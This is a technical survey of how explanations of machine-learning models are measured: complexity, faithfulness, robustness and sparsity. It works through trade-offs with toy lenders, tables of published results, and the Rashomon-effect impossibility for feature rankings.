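When the explanation is a surrogate model, researchers measure its size, usually by counting the nonzero weights in a linear model or the nodes in a decision tree. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (2025) notes that such counts can't be compared across kinds of model. It recommends "decision complexity", which Jo and colleagues (2023) define as the smallest number of parameters a classifier needs to make a prediction for a new case. This definition is still open to interpretation, because a full tree with four layers of yes-or-no questions uses only four of them for any one case but needs all 15 to handle every possible case.

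The size of a set of rules can be measured in several ways, including the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. Suppose that both toy lenders approve anyone who scores at least 1 and refuse everyone else. The OR lender's policy takes two rules with one condition each: approve if there is a salary, and approve if there is a guarantor. The AND lender's policy takes one rule with two conditions: approve if there is a salary and a guarantor.

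| Measure | OR lender | AND lender |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 2 | 1 |
| Conditions in the longest rule | 1 | 2 |
| Conditions in total | 2 | 2 |

The AND lender has fewer rules, the OR lender has shorter ones, and both have the same total number of conditions. Subhash and colleagues list all three measures, along with others for nested rules, in which an outer condition selects a group of cases and an inner one decides them. One of these counts the different outer conditions, and another counts the features that appear in both the outer and the inner condition. Narayanan and colleagues (2018) also count repeated terms and "cognitive chunks", the distinct concepts a reader must keep in mind. A list that mentions salary in ten rules has ten conditions but perhaps only one concept. Finding out which measure best predicts a reader's effort requires user studies.

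### A fixed budget of features

Effective complexity counts the features needed at a fixed level of error. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) instead limits the number of features and measures the error of a linear surrogate. It converts every input into yes-or-no features, coded as +1 and −1, and allows at most k nonzero weights. Most of its experiments set this sparsity limit to five, because psychological studies suggest that people can handle only four or five interacting variables at once.

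They also require "anchoring", a form of sum completeness in which the contributions add up to the model's exact output for the case being explained. An explanation of an 8% interest rate might be that a short credit history adds 11 points and a low debt ratio subtracts 3.

Koriche and colleagues measure two kinds of error on randomly altered copies of the case:

- fidelity error = the average of ¼·(surrogate's output − model's output)² over all the copies
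- relevance error = the average of ¼·(model's output for the copy − model's output for the original case)² over the copies to which the surrogate gives the same output as to the original case

Fidelity measures how well the surrogate predicts the model, while relevance measures whether the model treats cases alike when the explanation doesn't distinguish them. Suppose the model approved an applicant, and the explanation gives an income of at least 65,000 and a debt ratio of at most 30%. If the model rejects 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions, the relevance error is 0.02. Multiplying all the surrogate's weights by ten would ruin its fidelity but leave the relevance error unchanged, because the same cases would still get equal outputs from the surrogate.

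If a surrogate is anchored, its fidelity error limits its relevance error. An anchored surrogate outputs the model's original score on every copy it can't distinguish from the original, so that copy has the same error under both formulas. The fidelity error is therefore at least the relevance error times the share of such copies. In the main experiments, each feature kept its value with probability 0.73, so at least 0.73⁵, or 21%, of the copies kept all five named features. The relevance error can then be at most about 4.8 times the fidelity error. A low relevance error doesn't guarantee a low fidelity error, because the explanation may still predict badly on other copies.

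Koriche and colleagues trained small neural networks on 16 public datasets, eight for yes-or-no decisions and eight for numerical predictions, with 12 to 1,652 features each. They explained ten cases per dataset. An optimisation program searched for the anchored explanation with the lowest fidelity error, and they compared the results with LIME, which also used five weights but had no anchoring requirement. These are the average errors on four of the datasets:

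| Dataset | Fidelity error, anchored | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, anchored | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| Adult | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| Cancer Drug Response | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

LIME had the lower fidelity error on 14 of the 16 datasets, but the higher relevance error on 15, with a tie on the last. The errors varied widely among the ten cases per dataset, so the result on any one dataset could be partly luck, but luck is unlikely to explain such a consistent reversal. Koriche and colleagues attribute LIME's better fidelity to its lack of anchoring. LIME missed the model's actual output in all 160 cases. In seven of the 80 yes-or-no cases, it missed by more than 1, enough for the surrogate to give the wrong answer.

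They conclude that relevance matters more to users. That is reasonable for users who want to know whether the named features determine the decision, but those who want to predict how the output changes across many similar cases have a reason to prefer fidelity.

On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues raised the budget from one feature to eight, the relevance error of the anchored explanations fell at every step. LIME's error was always higher. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, it sometimes rose as the budget grew, and at eight features it was about four times that of the anchored explanation. Naming more features can increase the relevance error if the model approved someone in spite of one of them. For example, an explanation that adds "short credit history" to the reasons for an approval describes a group in which the model may refuse more people.

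Koriche and colleagues also tried replacing the limit of five nonzero weights with a limit of five on the sum of the weights' absolute values (the L1 norm). The resulting explanations had between 13 and about 1,400 nonzero weights. The model's outputs lie between −1 and 1, so an L1 limit of five allows hundreds of small weights. Even the limit on nonzero weights counts yes-or-no features rather than the attributes a user would recognise. Income, for example, becomes four features, one for each range, so an explanation with five weights might concern five attributes or only two.

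### Lengthening an explanation until it is faithful

Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, apply the logic of effective complexity to prose. They start with symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits the data. A language model then explains the formula in words at the first of five levels of detail:

1. the overall trend
2. each term and the direction of its effect
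3. the relative size of the effects
4. curves and interactions
5. a full account of every term

A second copy of the language model tries to recover the formula from the explanation. The explanation passes if the recovered formula stays close enough to the original on 200 random inputs. Otherwise, the first copy writes a new explanation at the next level.

Mayrhuber and colleagues ran this procedure 250 times on five datasets, and 84% of the runs produced an explanation that passed. Most of these explanations needed little detail, with 57% of all runs passing by the second level. A pass means only that the text matches the formula, which may still fit the data poorly. On one dataset the formulas explained at most 30% of the variation, yet 90% of the runs passed.

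Longer formulas tended to need more detailed explanations, but the correlation between a formula's size and the level of detail it needed was only 0.28, so size accounted for about 8% of the variation in level. In four of the five datasets, the level varied more between repeated attempts to explain the same formula than between different formulas. The formulas were short, with 3 to 17 parts, and a wider range of sizes might show a stronger correlation.

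The level is also an imperfect measure of an explanation's complexity, because it reflects how much detail the prompt requested, not how long or difficult the text was. A text passed only if the formula recovered from it differed from the original by at most 2% of the data's standard deviation. The direction of each effect alone would rarely be enough to recover a formula's coefficients so precisely, so some texts that passed at the second level probably contained more detail than the prompt requested.

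## How far can faithfulness, robustness and sparsity be balanced?

Lengthening an explanation until it passes a faithfulness test trades simplicity for faithfulness. A more general method is to weight each property and compute the explanation with the best weighted total. How much of one property is lost to improve another depends on the formulas used to measure them, and there are several for robustness alone.

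### Three measures of robustness

Write E(x) for the explanation of an input x, and let x′ be any input within a distance r of x. In the formulas below, ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. Lower is better for all three:

- largest change = maximum of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖
- change per unit of distance = maximum of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖
- average change = mean of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖

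Suppose three methods each explain a loan decision with a single number for income, and r is 0.1. As income moves away from the applicant's, their explanations change in different ways:

| Behaviour of the explanation | Largest change | Change per unit of distance | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts by 5 per unit of income | 0.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Jumps by 0.1 once income differs by 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.099 |
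| Jumps by 1, but only for incomes 0.098 to 0.1 higher | 1 | 10 | 0.01 |

Each method is best on one formula. A rule that the explanation may change by at most 0.2 accepts the small jump and rejects the drift, while a limit of 20 per unit of distance does the opposite. The jump of 1 barely changes the average, because it affects only 1% of nearby incomes. The average may therefore suit someone who compares ordinary applicants, but not someone who fears manipulation, since an attacker would look for those incomes.

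The change per unit of distance can also grow without limit. If the OR lender accepts fractional values, an applicant with a salary of 0.80 and a guarantor of 0.79 has the gradient (1, 0, 0.5). Raising the guarantor to 0.81 changes it to (0, 1, 0.5). The explanation changes by 1.41 over a distance of 0.02, or 71 per unit, and the ratio keeps rising for pairs closer to the tie. The largest change never exceeds 1.41. Yeh and colleagues prefer the largest change partly for this reason, since many neural networks have similar kinks.

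Researchers also disagree about which inputs to compare. Yeh and colleagues allow any input within the radius, while Bhatt and colleagues count only data points for which the model gives the same output. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that current metrics largely ignore differences in the output, and so may expose a weakness of the network instead of the attribution method. If a model's behaviour changes abruptly, a faithful explanation has to change too.

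The distance between attributions may be the wrong measure for users who read only the top-ranked features. A change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) covers a distance of only 0.03 but replaces the most important feature, while a change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) covers 0.42 and does not change the ranking. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, point out that researchers often optimise such distances and then evaluate robustness by how many of the top features stay the same.

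An explanation that never changes gets a perfect score on all of these formulas, even if it has nothing to do with the model. Robustness is therefore worth measuring only together with another property.

### Minimising a weighted sum

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, turn each property into a loss, a number that is lower when the explanation has more of the property. The user gives each loss a weight, and a program finds the attributions that minimise the weighted sum. These are the losses, each added up over all the inputs to be explained:

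| Property | Loss |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness as gradient matching | Squared distance between the attribution and the model's gradient |
| Faithfulness as function matching | Squared difference between the model's output and the sum of each attribution times its feature |
| Robustness as average difference | Squared distance between the explanations of every pair of inputs, weighted by how similar the inputs are |
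| Robustness as maximum difference | Squared distance between an input's explanation and the one furthest from it |
| Smoothness | Squared differences between the attributions of similar features, such as neighbouring pixels |
| Complexity | L1 sum of the attributions |

A case with one feature and two inputs can be worked out by hand. Suppose the model's gradient is 4 at one input and 0 at the other. With gradient matching, average difference and a weight of λ on robustness, the explanations e₁ and e₂ should minimise

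(e₁ − 4)² + e₂² + λ(e₁ − e₂)².

At the minimum, the slope of this sum is zero in both e₁ and e₂, which gives two equations:

- e₁ − 4 + λ(e₁ − e₂) = 0
- e₂ − λ(e₁ − e₂) = 0

Adding them gives e₁ + e₂ = 4, so the average explanation stays at 2. Subtracting them gives (1 + 2λ)(e₁ − e₂) = 4. The difference between the explanations is therefore the difference between the gradients times 1/(1 + 2λ), whatever the two gradients are. With equal weights, λ = 1, the gap of 4 shrinks to 1.33:

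| λ | Explanations | Faithfulness loss | Robustness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 3 and 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.67 and 1.33 | 3.56 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.4 and 1.6 | 5.12 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 2 and 2 | 8 | 0 |

All these pairs lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of solutions for which improving one objective means worsening another. The first gains in robustness add little faithfulness loss. Moving from the raw gradients to 3 and 1 removes three quarters of the robustness loss and adds 2 points of faithfulness loss, while removing the last quarter adds another 6. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) also uses the Pareto frontier, to choose which decision nodes of a group of decision trees to show a user.

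Sparsity is a third competing goal. The feature has no effect at the second input, so a faithful explanation would give it an attribution of 0 there, but the balanced explanation gives it 1.33. Adding a complexity term, μ(|e₁| + |e₂|), lowers both attributions by μ/2. Bringing the second back to 0 requires a μ of 2.67, which also lowers the first to 1.33, a third of the true slope.

The weights are easy to adjust but hard to interpret. If N inputs are treated as equally similar, the same derivation gives a factor of 1/(1 + Nλ), so with 100 inputs a λ of 1 leaves about 1% of the original differences. Tadesse and colleagues' formula also counts every pair twice, which doubles the effect of λ. A user who wants robustness and faithfulness to count equally would have to examine the resulting explanations, because the weights alone don't show what counting equally means.

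### Explaining inputs that arrive later

This calculation needs the full list of inputs in advance. If new loan applicants keep arriving, the program needs a rule that gives every possible applicant an explanation, and all the explanations have to be consistent with one another. Tadesse and colleagues obtain one from Gaussian process regression, a standard method for estimating an unknown function from noisy measurements. The argument goes as follows:

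1. Treat the ideal explanation as an unknown function of the input. Before seeing any data, assume that functions which give similar inputs similar explanations are more probable.
2. Treat the model's gradient at each input as a measurement of that function plus random noise.
3. Multiply the two probabilities, as Bayes' rule requires, and look for the most probable function.
4. Take the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The noise contributes the squared distance from the gradients, which is the faithfulness loss. The initial assumption contributes the squared differences between explanations, which are the robustness and smoothness losses.

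The most probable function therefore minimises the weighted sum, and a standard formula gives its value at any new input. In the two-input case, λ equals the variance of the noise divided by the variance expected in the difference between the explanations. Choosing a large λ means assuming that the gradients are noisy and the ideal explanation hardly varies.

The proof holds in the limit of many sampled inputs, when the initial assumption does not fix the explanation's average level. It also requires a particular form of similarity weights and covers only gradient matching, average difference and smoothness. Tadesse and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on 1,000 photographs, using up to 1,000 others as reference points. As they added reference points, the total loss rapidly approached that of explanations optimised for the known list.

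The noise is only a mathematical device. A program can compute the gradient exactly, so there is no measurement error to correct. If the model's slope is 4 at one input and 0 at another, reporting 2.67 and 1.33 understates a real difference in the model's behaviour because the user prefers similar explanations.

### How the existing methods compare

Tadesse and colleagues compared their method with four others. SmoothGrad and LIME both rely on noisy copies of the input. AGG, by Decker and colleagues, finds the best weighted average of existing explanations, in this case three from SmoothGrad and three from LIME. MOFAE, by Wang and colleagues, uses a genetic algorithm that repeatedly varies a pool of explanations and keeps those that no other explanation beats on every property. The main tests used eight formulas with three features each, including cubic, exponential and wave-like ones, on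 a grid of inputs between −5 and 5.

People often expect more noise in SmoothGrad to buy more robustness at the price of faithfulness. On the cubic formula, more noise left robustness unchanged and only reduced faithfulness. On the exponential one, it could make both worse. A little algebra shows why. This is what noise with variance δ² does to the gradient when there is one feature:

| Model | Gradient | Average gradient with noise | Differences between inputs |
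|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 3x² | 3x² + 3δ² | Stay the same |
| eˣ | eˣ | eˣ times e^(δ²/2) | Grow |
| sin x | cos x | cos x times e^(−δ²/2) | Shrink |

Only the sine wave shows the expected trade-off.

The explanations AGG started from limited its results, and it did not reach the frontier on the cubic formula. MOFAE missed the most robust part of the frontier for the cubic and exponential formulas, and its users can't choose where on the frontier the explanations fall. MOFAE took 40.5 seconds per setting and AGG took 33.0, compared with 0.39 for SmoothGrad, 0.13 for LIME and less than 0.01 for direct optimisation. Tadesse and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes slow for large inputs when it has to solve a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with squared terms.

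Direct optimisation was bound to do well here, because the tests scored explanations on the same losses that it minimises. The main tests also treated all pairs of inputs as equally similar, even though SmoothGrad and LIME were designed to describe a model near one input. An explanation was therefore penalised as much for differing between inputs of −5 and 5 as for differing between two neighbouring inputs. Still, the comparison shows that the noise settings of SmoothGrad and LIME are an unreliable way to control these particular properties.

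The choice of weights can change which feature an explanation ranks as most important. On the cubic formula, explanations with robustness-faithfulness weights at opposite ends of the range disagreed on the top feature for 22% of inputs. Tadesse and colleagues also found that robustness and smoothness are different ways to address grainy heat maps for photographs. SmoothGrad made the attributions for similar images more alike, but neighbouring pixels could still have very different attributions.

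Møller and colleagues optimise insertion and deletion scores directly, and report that their sparse explanations were on average more faithful and more robust than those from the methods they compared against. This result does not rule out a trade-off among the best explanations, because an explanation that starts below the frontier can improve on several properties at once.

### Matching slopes or matching outputs

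Whether sparsity conflicts with faithfulness can depend on which faithfulness loss the user chooses. Take the linear model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ at the input (1, 2, 4), where the output is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8:

| Explanation | Features used | Gradient-matching loss | Function-matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 36 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 1 | 6 | 0 |

The explanation (0, 0, 2) outputs 2 × 4 = 8, so it matches the model's output exactly with one feature. But all three of its slopes are wrong, and its gradient-matching loss is 2² + 1² + 1² = 6. Every explanation with fewer than three features has some gradient-matching loss. The best one-feature explanation under gradient matching is (2, 0, 0), which has the highest function-matching loss in this table.

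Function matching at one input imposes one equation on three unknown attributions, so many explanations satisfy it. Any feature with a nonzero value can account for the whole output if its attribution is large enough. A complexity loss favors the explanation with the lowest L1 sum, which uses only the feature with the largest value. Here that is feature 3, so even a very small weight on complexity leads to an explanation close to (0, 0, 2).

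The same freedom can remove a conflict with robustness. The model x₁² + x₂² returns 1 at (1, 0) and 4 at (0, 2). The constant explanation (1, 2) matches both outputs, even though the model's gradients at those points are (2, 0) and (0, 4). Tadesse and colleagues state that their four properties can all be optimal at once only if the model is linear. This is false for function matching on a short list of inputs. Under gradient matching, linearity isn't enough to make all four optimal, as the three-feature model shows.

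Matching outputs throughout a neighbourhood removes this freedom. Suppose the tester changes the three features by small amounts u₁, u₂ and u₃. The linear model's output becomes 8 + 2u₁ + u₂ + u₃, while the explanation (0, 0, 2) predicts 8 + 2u₃. The error is 2u₁ + u₂ − u₃. If the changes are independent, with mean 0 and variance s², the mean squared error is (4 + 1 + 1)s² = 6s². For any explanation of a linear model,

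neighbourhood loss = function-matching loss at x + s² × gradient-matching loss.

An explanation can now have zero loss only if all its slopes are right. For a curved model, this holds approximately in a small neighbourhood. The conflict with sparsity therefore returns once the explanation has to predict the effect of changing any feature. In a larger neighbourhood, the best explanation may no longer be the gradient, which matters for smoothing.

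### When smoothing improves faithfulness

Smoothing replaces the explanation of an input x with an average of the explanations of inputs around x. Yeh and colleagues prove that the largest change of a smoothed explanation is at most the average of the original explanation's largest changes around x. Bhatt and colleagues similarly prove that when different methods are averaged, the average change of the combined explanation is at most the weighted average of the methods' own average changes.

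One might expect faithfulness to suffer. Yeh and colleagues measure it with infidelity, the error in predicting how the output falls under chosen perturbations, and prove that

infidelity after smoothing ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the original explanations around x.

C₁ is small when the model's response to the perturbations varies much less across nearby inputs than the explanations' predictions do. C₂ is never above 1 and is small when the errors at nearby inputs have opposite signs and cancel. If the fraction is below 1, smoothing usually improves both properties. The theorem as printed allows C₁ up to 0.71, but the bound is informative only when C₁ is below 0.25, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

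Their experiments fit this account. These are averages over 50 images per dataset for gradient×input, before and after smoothing:

| Dataset | Largest change | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |

When Yeh and colleagues widened the smoothing radius on the digits from 0.1 to 2, the explanation became steadily more robust, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. The explanation they computed to minimise infidelity had the lowest infidelity and was the most robust on the digits. On ImageNet it had by far the lowest infidelity (0.04) but was the least robust, with the largest change of any method (1.33).

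Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, reach a less favourable conclusion. They prove that making SmoothGrad more robust can reduce its faithfulness, and support this with tests of six explanation methods on four network architectures. The two results are compatible because they use different measures of faithfulness. According to Tadesse and colleagues, Tan and Tian's measure is equivalent to gradient matching when the perturbations are Gaussian and the usual distance is used. The raw gradient has a gradient-matching loss of 0, so any smoothing that changes it must reduce faithfulness by this measure.

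Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model with two features, a and b, whose inputs fall into narrow stripes. Within each stripe the output depends on only one feature, and the active feature alternates from stripe to stripe. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that b is irrelevant, but raising b to 15.9 raises the output to 18. Heavily smoothing the gradient gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the rise of 2.

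The raw gradient is right for a very small change. Raising b from 11.9 to 11.95 leaves the output at 16, while the smoothed explanation predicts a small rise. Smoothing therefore helps in estimating the effect of a large change but is misleading for a tiny one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly concludes that the real tension is between fidelity at one point and average fidelity over a neighbourhood.

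Later work on this trade-off also tends to measure faithfulness against the unsmoothed explanation. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, find that stronger smoothing makes a map less faithful to the original gradient map but more stable when the model is retrained. Mehrpanah (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, describes SmoothGrad as explaining a surrogate that lacks the network's fine-grained variation, which makes the map simpler but less faithful. This description is accurate because an average of gradients is the exact gradient of a model whose outputs are averaged in the same way.

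### Training a more robust model

Tan and Tian also prove that a robust model gives robust explanations without smoothing. One way to make a model robust is adversarial training, which trains it to handle examples altered to make it fail. Yeh and colleagues found that this made explanations both more robust and more faithful on handwritten digits. The gradient-based explanation's largest change fell from 2.32 to 0.21, and its infidelity fell from 2.42 to 0.36.

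A more recent test shows that this success depends on the robustness formula. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trained networks on three image datasets in the ordinary way, with adversarial training, and with adversarial training plus a layer that blurs the network's internal features. They measured sparsity with the Gini index and robustness in two ways. One formula compares the maps before and after adding noise to the image. The other, relative output stability, divides the relative change in the map by the change in the network's outputs. Adversarial training improved the first and worsened the second on every dataset. These are the results for plain gradients:

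| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Gini index (higher is sparser) | Relative output stability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial with blur | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with blur | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
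| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette, adversarial with blur | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that after adversarial training the map can fluctuate even when the outputs hardly change. But the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the outputs can also rise because the outputs change less. If the change in the map falls from 0.4 to 0.2 while the change in the outputs falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the ratio doubles from 2 to 4, even though the map is steadier. Adversarial training is meant to steady the outputs, so this may explain part of the result.

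The blurring layer kept most of the sparsity and improved the output-based score, though hardly at all on CIFAR-10, and the score never reached the level of ordinary training. Plain gradients from the network with this layer were slightly more faithful than those from the other two networks on all three datasets, as measured by ROAD, which removes pixels without retraining. But the retrained networks were at least nine percentage points less accurate.

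Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps from the first two datasets to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the map justified trust in the classification. The average rating was 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with the blurring layer. The networks with ordinary training were the most accurate, but their maps received the lowest ratings. These ratings measure how convincing the maps looked rather than their faithfulness.

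### Faithfulness for different groups

Explanations can also be faithful on average but unfaithful for some groups of people. Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) measured this with two formulas, which Subhash and colleagues set out in their survey. One gives the largest amount by which any group's faithfulness falls below the overall average, and the other gives the average difference in faithfulness between pairs of groups.

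Suppose a bank explains its model with a simpler surrogate, and 90% of applicants belong to group A and 10% to group B. Faithfulness is the share of applicants for whom the surrogate gives the same answer as the model:

| Surrogate | Group A | Group B | Average | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on average | 95% | 65% | 92% | 27 points |
| Best for the worst-off group | 88% | 85% | 87.7% | 2.7 points |
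| Equally poor for both | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The first surrogate has the highest average faithfulness, even though it misdescribes the model for a third of group B. Choosing the surrogate with the smallest shortfall would select the last one, which is worse for everybody. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest maximising faithfulness for the worst-served group. Here that means choosing the second surrogate, which lowers average faithfulness by 4.3 points.

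## Can one explanation have every property at once?

For some models, it can. Take a model with ten features, f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, which ignores the other eight. Suppose the features are independent, so that knowing one reveals nothing about the others. At the input where all ten equal 1, with a baseline of zeros, the attribution (3, 1, 0, …, 0) does well on most formulations:

| Property | Formulation | Result |
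|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Infidelity | 0, whichever features the tester removes |
| Faithfulness | Sufficiency gap of {1, 2} | 0, the best possible |
| Faithfulness | Comprehensiveness of {1, 2} | 4, the best possible |
| Completeness | Sum completeness and sensitivity-n | Satisfied for every number of features |
| Sparsity | Nonzero count | 2, the fewest that reproduce the score |
| Robustness | Largest change, reading the numbers as slopes | 0 |
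| Retraining stability | Change after training again | Close to 0, given enough data |

Even here, some formulations conflict. An L1 penalty favours smaller numbers than the true ones, and a limit of one feature would exclude x₂.

Three proofs from 2026 concern models that lack one of these advantages: independent features, a short formula, or an output that changes gradually.

### Ranking features that can replace each other

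Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, such as the average size of their SHAP values. They define three requirements:

- faithful: feature j ranks above feature k whenever the model's attribution for j is larger
- stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce
- complete: of any two features, one ranks above the other

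"Complete" here means that the ranking has no ties. It has nothing to do with attributions adding up.

The requirements conflict when equally good models rely on different features. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of the same event. Suppose that in one town almost everyone has both a salary and a guarantor, or neither. These two lenders would then make nearly the same decisions:

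- Lender A: f(x) = x₁ + 0.5·x₃
- Lender B: f(x) = x₂ + 0.5·x₃

Lender A relies on the salary and ignores the guarantor, and lender B does the opposite. The proof that no ranking meets all three requirements is short:

1. A complete ranking puts either the salary or the guarantor higher. Suppose it is the salary.
2. A stable ranking is the same for both lenders, so the salary is also higher for lender B.
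3. A ranking that is faithful to lender B puts the guarantor higher, which is a contradiction.

Starting with the guarantor leads to the same contradiction with lender A. A computer has checked the proof in Lean, a language for formal mathematics.

Taken literally, the definitions conflict even without completeness. A ranking faithful to lender A must put the salary higher, and one faithful to lender B must put the guarantor higher, so a tie is unfaithful to both. Completeness matters only if faithfulness has the weaker meaning that a ranking never contradicts the model, which a tie satisfies for both lenders. Caraker and colleagues use this weaker meaning when they measure how unfaithful a ranking is, and their advice to pick two of the three properties makes sense only under it.

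The short proof doesn't use correlation either, but correlation makes training likely to produce such pairs of models. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping them inside any model gives another model with the same expected error and the two attributions reversed. A training procedure that favors neither feature will produce each order half of the time, so the order will differ between two separately trained models with probability ½. On a breast cancer dataset, Caraker and colleagues observed a rate of 48%.

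Correlated features are not always interchangeable, though. In one experiment, Caraker and colleagues varied both the correlation between two features and the difference between their true effects. This is how often retraining reversed their order:

| Correlation | Equal effects | Effects differ by 0.2 | Effects differ by 0.5 | Effects differ by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
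| 0.8 | 52% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

A moderate correlation did no harm when one feature was clearly more important. The exact threshold is uncertain because another experiment in the same paper, also with a correlation of 0.9, produced no reversals when the effects were 1.1 and 0.9.

### How unequal can equal features look?

Training can exaggerate the gap between two features as well as reverse their order. Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. If the first tree splits on the salary, it uses up the information that the salary shares with the guarantor. If the two features have correlation ρ, later trees can use only the remaining fraction 1 − ρ² of the guarantor's variation.

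In an idealised model with T trees of one split each, Caraker and colleagues calculate that

- the feature used first gets T / (2 − ρ²) splits
- the other feature gets (1 − ρ²)·T / (2 − ρ²) splits

If attributions are proportional to the number of splits, the ratio between the two features' attributions is 1/(1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.9 and 100 trees, one feature gets 84 splits and the other 16, a ratio of about 5.3, even though the two are equally informative.

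Real boosted trees were much less extreme, with a measured ratio between 1.3 and 2.5 at the same correlation, depending on their depth. One reason is that a yes-or-no split captures at most 2/π, or 64%, of the variation in a normally distributed feature, so the first tree leaves more for the others than the idealised model assumes. Correlation also can't be the only cause of the imbalance, because trees ten layers deep had a ratio of 2.2 at ρ = 0.3, where the formula gives 1.1.

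Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, tends to keep one of two interchangeable features and drop the other, which makes the ratio infinite. Random forests train their trees independently, so the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. Their rankings can still flip, but only between features with nearly equal scores.

### How common are the reversals?

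Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68% of them. They consider this an underestimate, because the survey had only a 32% chance of detecting instability at its 10% threshold.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) found less disagreement in a smaller study, *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. They trained 85 models of six kinds on each of two datasets, one of Californian house prices and one of wine ratings, and kept every model whose error was within 15% of the lowest. This left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. With SHAP, the top feature differed between two of these models in 10% of comparisons for houses and 12% for wine. With LIME, it differed in 3% for houses and less than 1% for wine.

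These figures don't contradict the survey, which counted datasets instead of pairs of models. Instability lower in a ranking can also leave the top feature unchanged. But the figures suggest that most users may still get the same main reason when some of a dataset's rankings are unstable.

Spieker and colleagues also checked whether the disagreements reflected real differences between models. If a house's location is the top feature in one model's explanation and its age is the top feature in another's, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. With SHAP, this did not hold in 76% of the disagreements about houses and 66% of those about wine. Many of the disagreements may therefore come from the explanation method. LIME's agreement isn't necessarily a strength either, since LIME may give similar explanations for models that work differently.

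Caraker and colleagues define faithfulness by the attributions instead of the model's behaviour, so a ranking that perfectly reproduces bad attributions counts as faithful. This makes the impossibility proof harder to interpret.

### Averaging over models and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues recommend training 25 or more models with different random seeds, averaging their attributions and reporting ties where the averages are too close to separate. Reporting ties is necessary as well as averaging because the averages of two exactly interchangeable features will still differ by a small random amount, and the feature with the larger average will rank first. They therefore recommend dividing the average difference by its standard error and reporting a tie if the result is below 1.96.

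Caraker and colleagues say in their summary that 25 models bring reversals below 1%, but in their comparison on artificial data, reversals fell from 16–19% to 3–4%. One pair of features in the breast cancer data still reversed 29.8% of the time with 25 models, and by their formula that pair requires about 120. Another method, which does not rank two features if their confidence intervals overlap, had reversal rates of 0.2% to 3.1% but ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs.

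For the applicant with all three features, lender A's attribution is (1, 0, 0.5) and lender B's is (0, 1, 0.5). Their average is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the same as the Shapley attribution for the OR and AND lenders. This average is a reasonable account of which features help predict repayment in this town, but it misdescribes both lenders, since each ignores one of the two tied features. Caraker and colleagues suggest telling a refused borrower that income and debt ratio were jointly the main factors. If the bank's model uses only income, that explanation is false of the model.

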